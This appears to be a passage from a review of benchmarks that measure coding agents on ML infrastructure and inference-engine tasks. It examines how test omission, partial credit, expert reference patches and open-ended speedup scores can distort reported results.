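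Leaving out any tests can only raise the success rate, so Williams and colleagues compared the effect of leaving out live-server tests with that of leaving out the same number of other tests. They could do this for 12 tasks with 396 patches. On average, 16 more patches passed when some of the live-server tests were left out, compared with eight when the same number of other tests were left out. The difference is about two percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 4.3), so live-server tests probably catch more faults than other tests, but the evidence is not conclusive.

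### Passing most of the tests

*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond engines to cover the software that companies build around their models, including data checks, training pipelines, prediction services and monitoring. It has 212 tasks from 31 public repositories, and 187 of the tasks count toward the results.

The tasks are written by a language model rather than taken from past code changes. The model reads a repository and writes a request that fits it, a correct solution, a plausible but faulty one, and tests that distinguish the two. This covers the different kinds of work evenly, but the requests may be more explicit than real ones. Two reviewers checked 25 of the generated tasks and confirmed that all were genuine examples of these kinds of work. When they checked 25 existing code changes that an automated filter had selected as suitable, both reviewers agreed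 on only 12.

In October 2026, the best agent was GPT-5.5 in Codex. It solved 31.2% of the tasks, passing every test for each, and passed 68.7% of the individual tests overall. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 19.4% of the tasks and passed 52.9% of the tests. In 57% of the tasks Codex failed, its code ran but did the wrong thing, and in 34% it had import problems or missing software packages.

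Tran and colleagues interpret the gap between 31.2% and 68.7% as substantial partial progress. But about 57% of the tests check existing behavior, and an agent that changed nothing should pass nearly all of those. Five of the six agents passed fewer tests than an agent that changed nothing should. One likely reason is that a broken import can make a whole group of tests fail, including tests of features that worked before.

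Codex's result also looks less impressive on the tasks it failed to solve. If every task had the same number of tests, Codex would have passed about 55% of the tests in those tasks, which is roughly what the unchanged code should achieve. Codex may have made progress on some of them, but the average does not show it.

Even real progress may be useless to a user, because a request has to pass through every part of the system. To serve the Gemma model, the engine has to load the weights, send each token to the right subnetworks, accept text and images, and return the answers in the right order. Incorrect routing makes the answers wrong even if everything else works. If a feature depends on five parts that each work independently with a probability of 90%, all five work only 59% of the time.

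The number of failed tests is also a weak indicator of how serious a fault is. One failure may involve only a rare input, while another may mean that the server never starts. All-or-nothing scoring avoids weighing these cases, but it gives a patch that an engineer could repair in five minutes the same score as a worthless one. This scoring suits agents that work unattended, but if an engineer reviews the patch, the time needed to finish it would be a better measure.

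### Expert patches and open-ended scores

A fixed reference measures whether an agent can solve a problem that an expert has already found and solved, so the researchers know that a solution exists. But the expert has already done some of the hardest work by noticing the bottleneck and deciding that it was worth fixing. In *InferenceBench* or ServerBench, the agent has to find bottlenecks and decide which are worth fixing.

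An expert patch is also not the best possible solution, because developers have to keep the code readable and compatible with many models and GPUs, and they may stop once a change is good enough. An agent that tunes its patch to one benchmark on one GPU can beat the expert with a patch the maintainers would reject. *ISO-Bench* also treats a patch that is 6% better than the expert's the same as one that is 60% better. An open-ended score gives more credit for the larger gain, as does *Φ-Bench* up to its limit.

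An open-ended score can include gains from other people's work. In *InferenceBench*, an agent that just installs vLLM gets an aggregate speedup of about 4× over plain PyTorch, because vLLM already contains years of merged improvements. The tasks in *ISO-Bench* start from an engine that already has most of those improvements, so a 21% gain there can reflect more engineering by the agent than a 300% gain over plain PyTorch.

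Good results on isolated patches do not guarantee a fast server, since even a much faster kernel may speed up the whole server only a little. An agent could match the expert on all 39 vLLM tasks and still work on the wrong bottleneck when nobody points out the right one.
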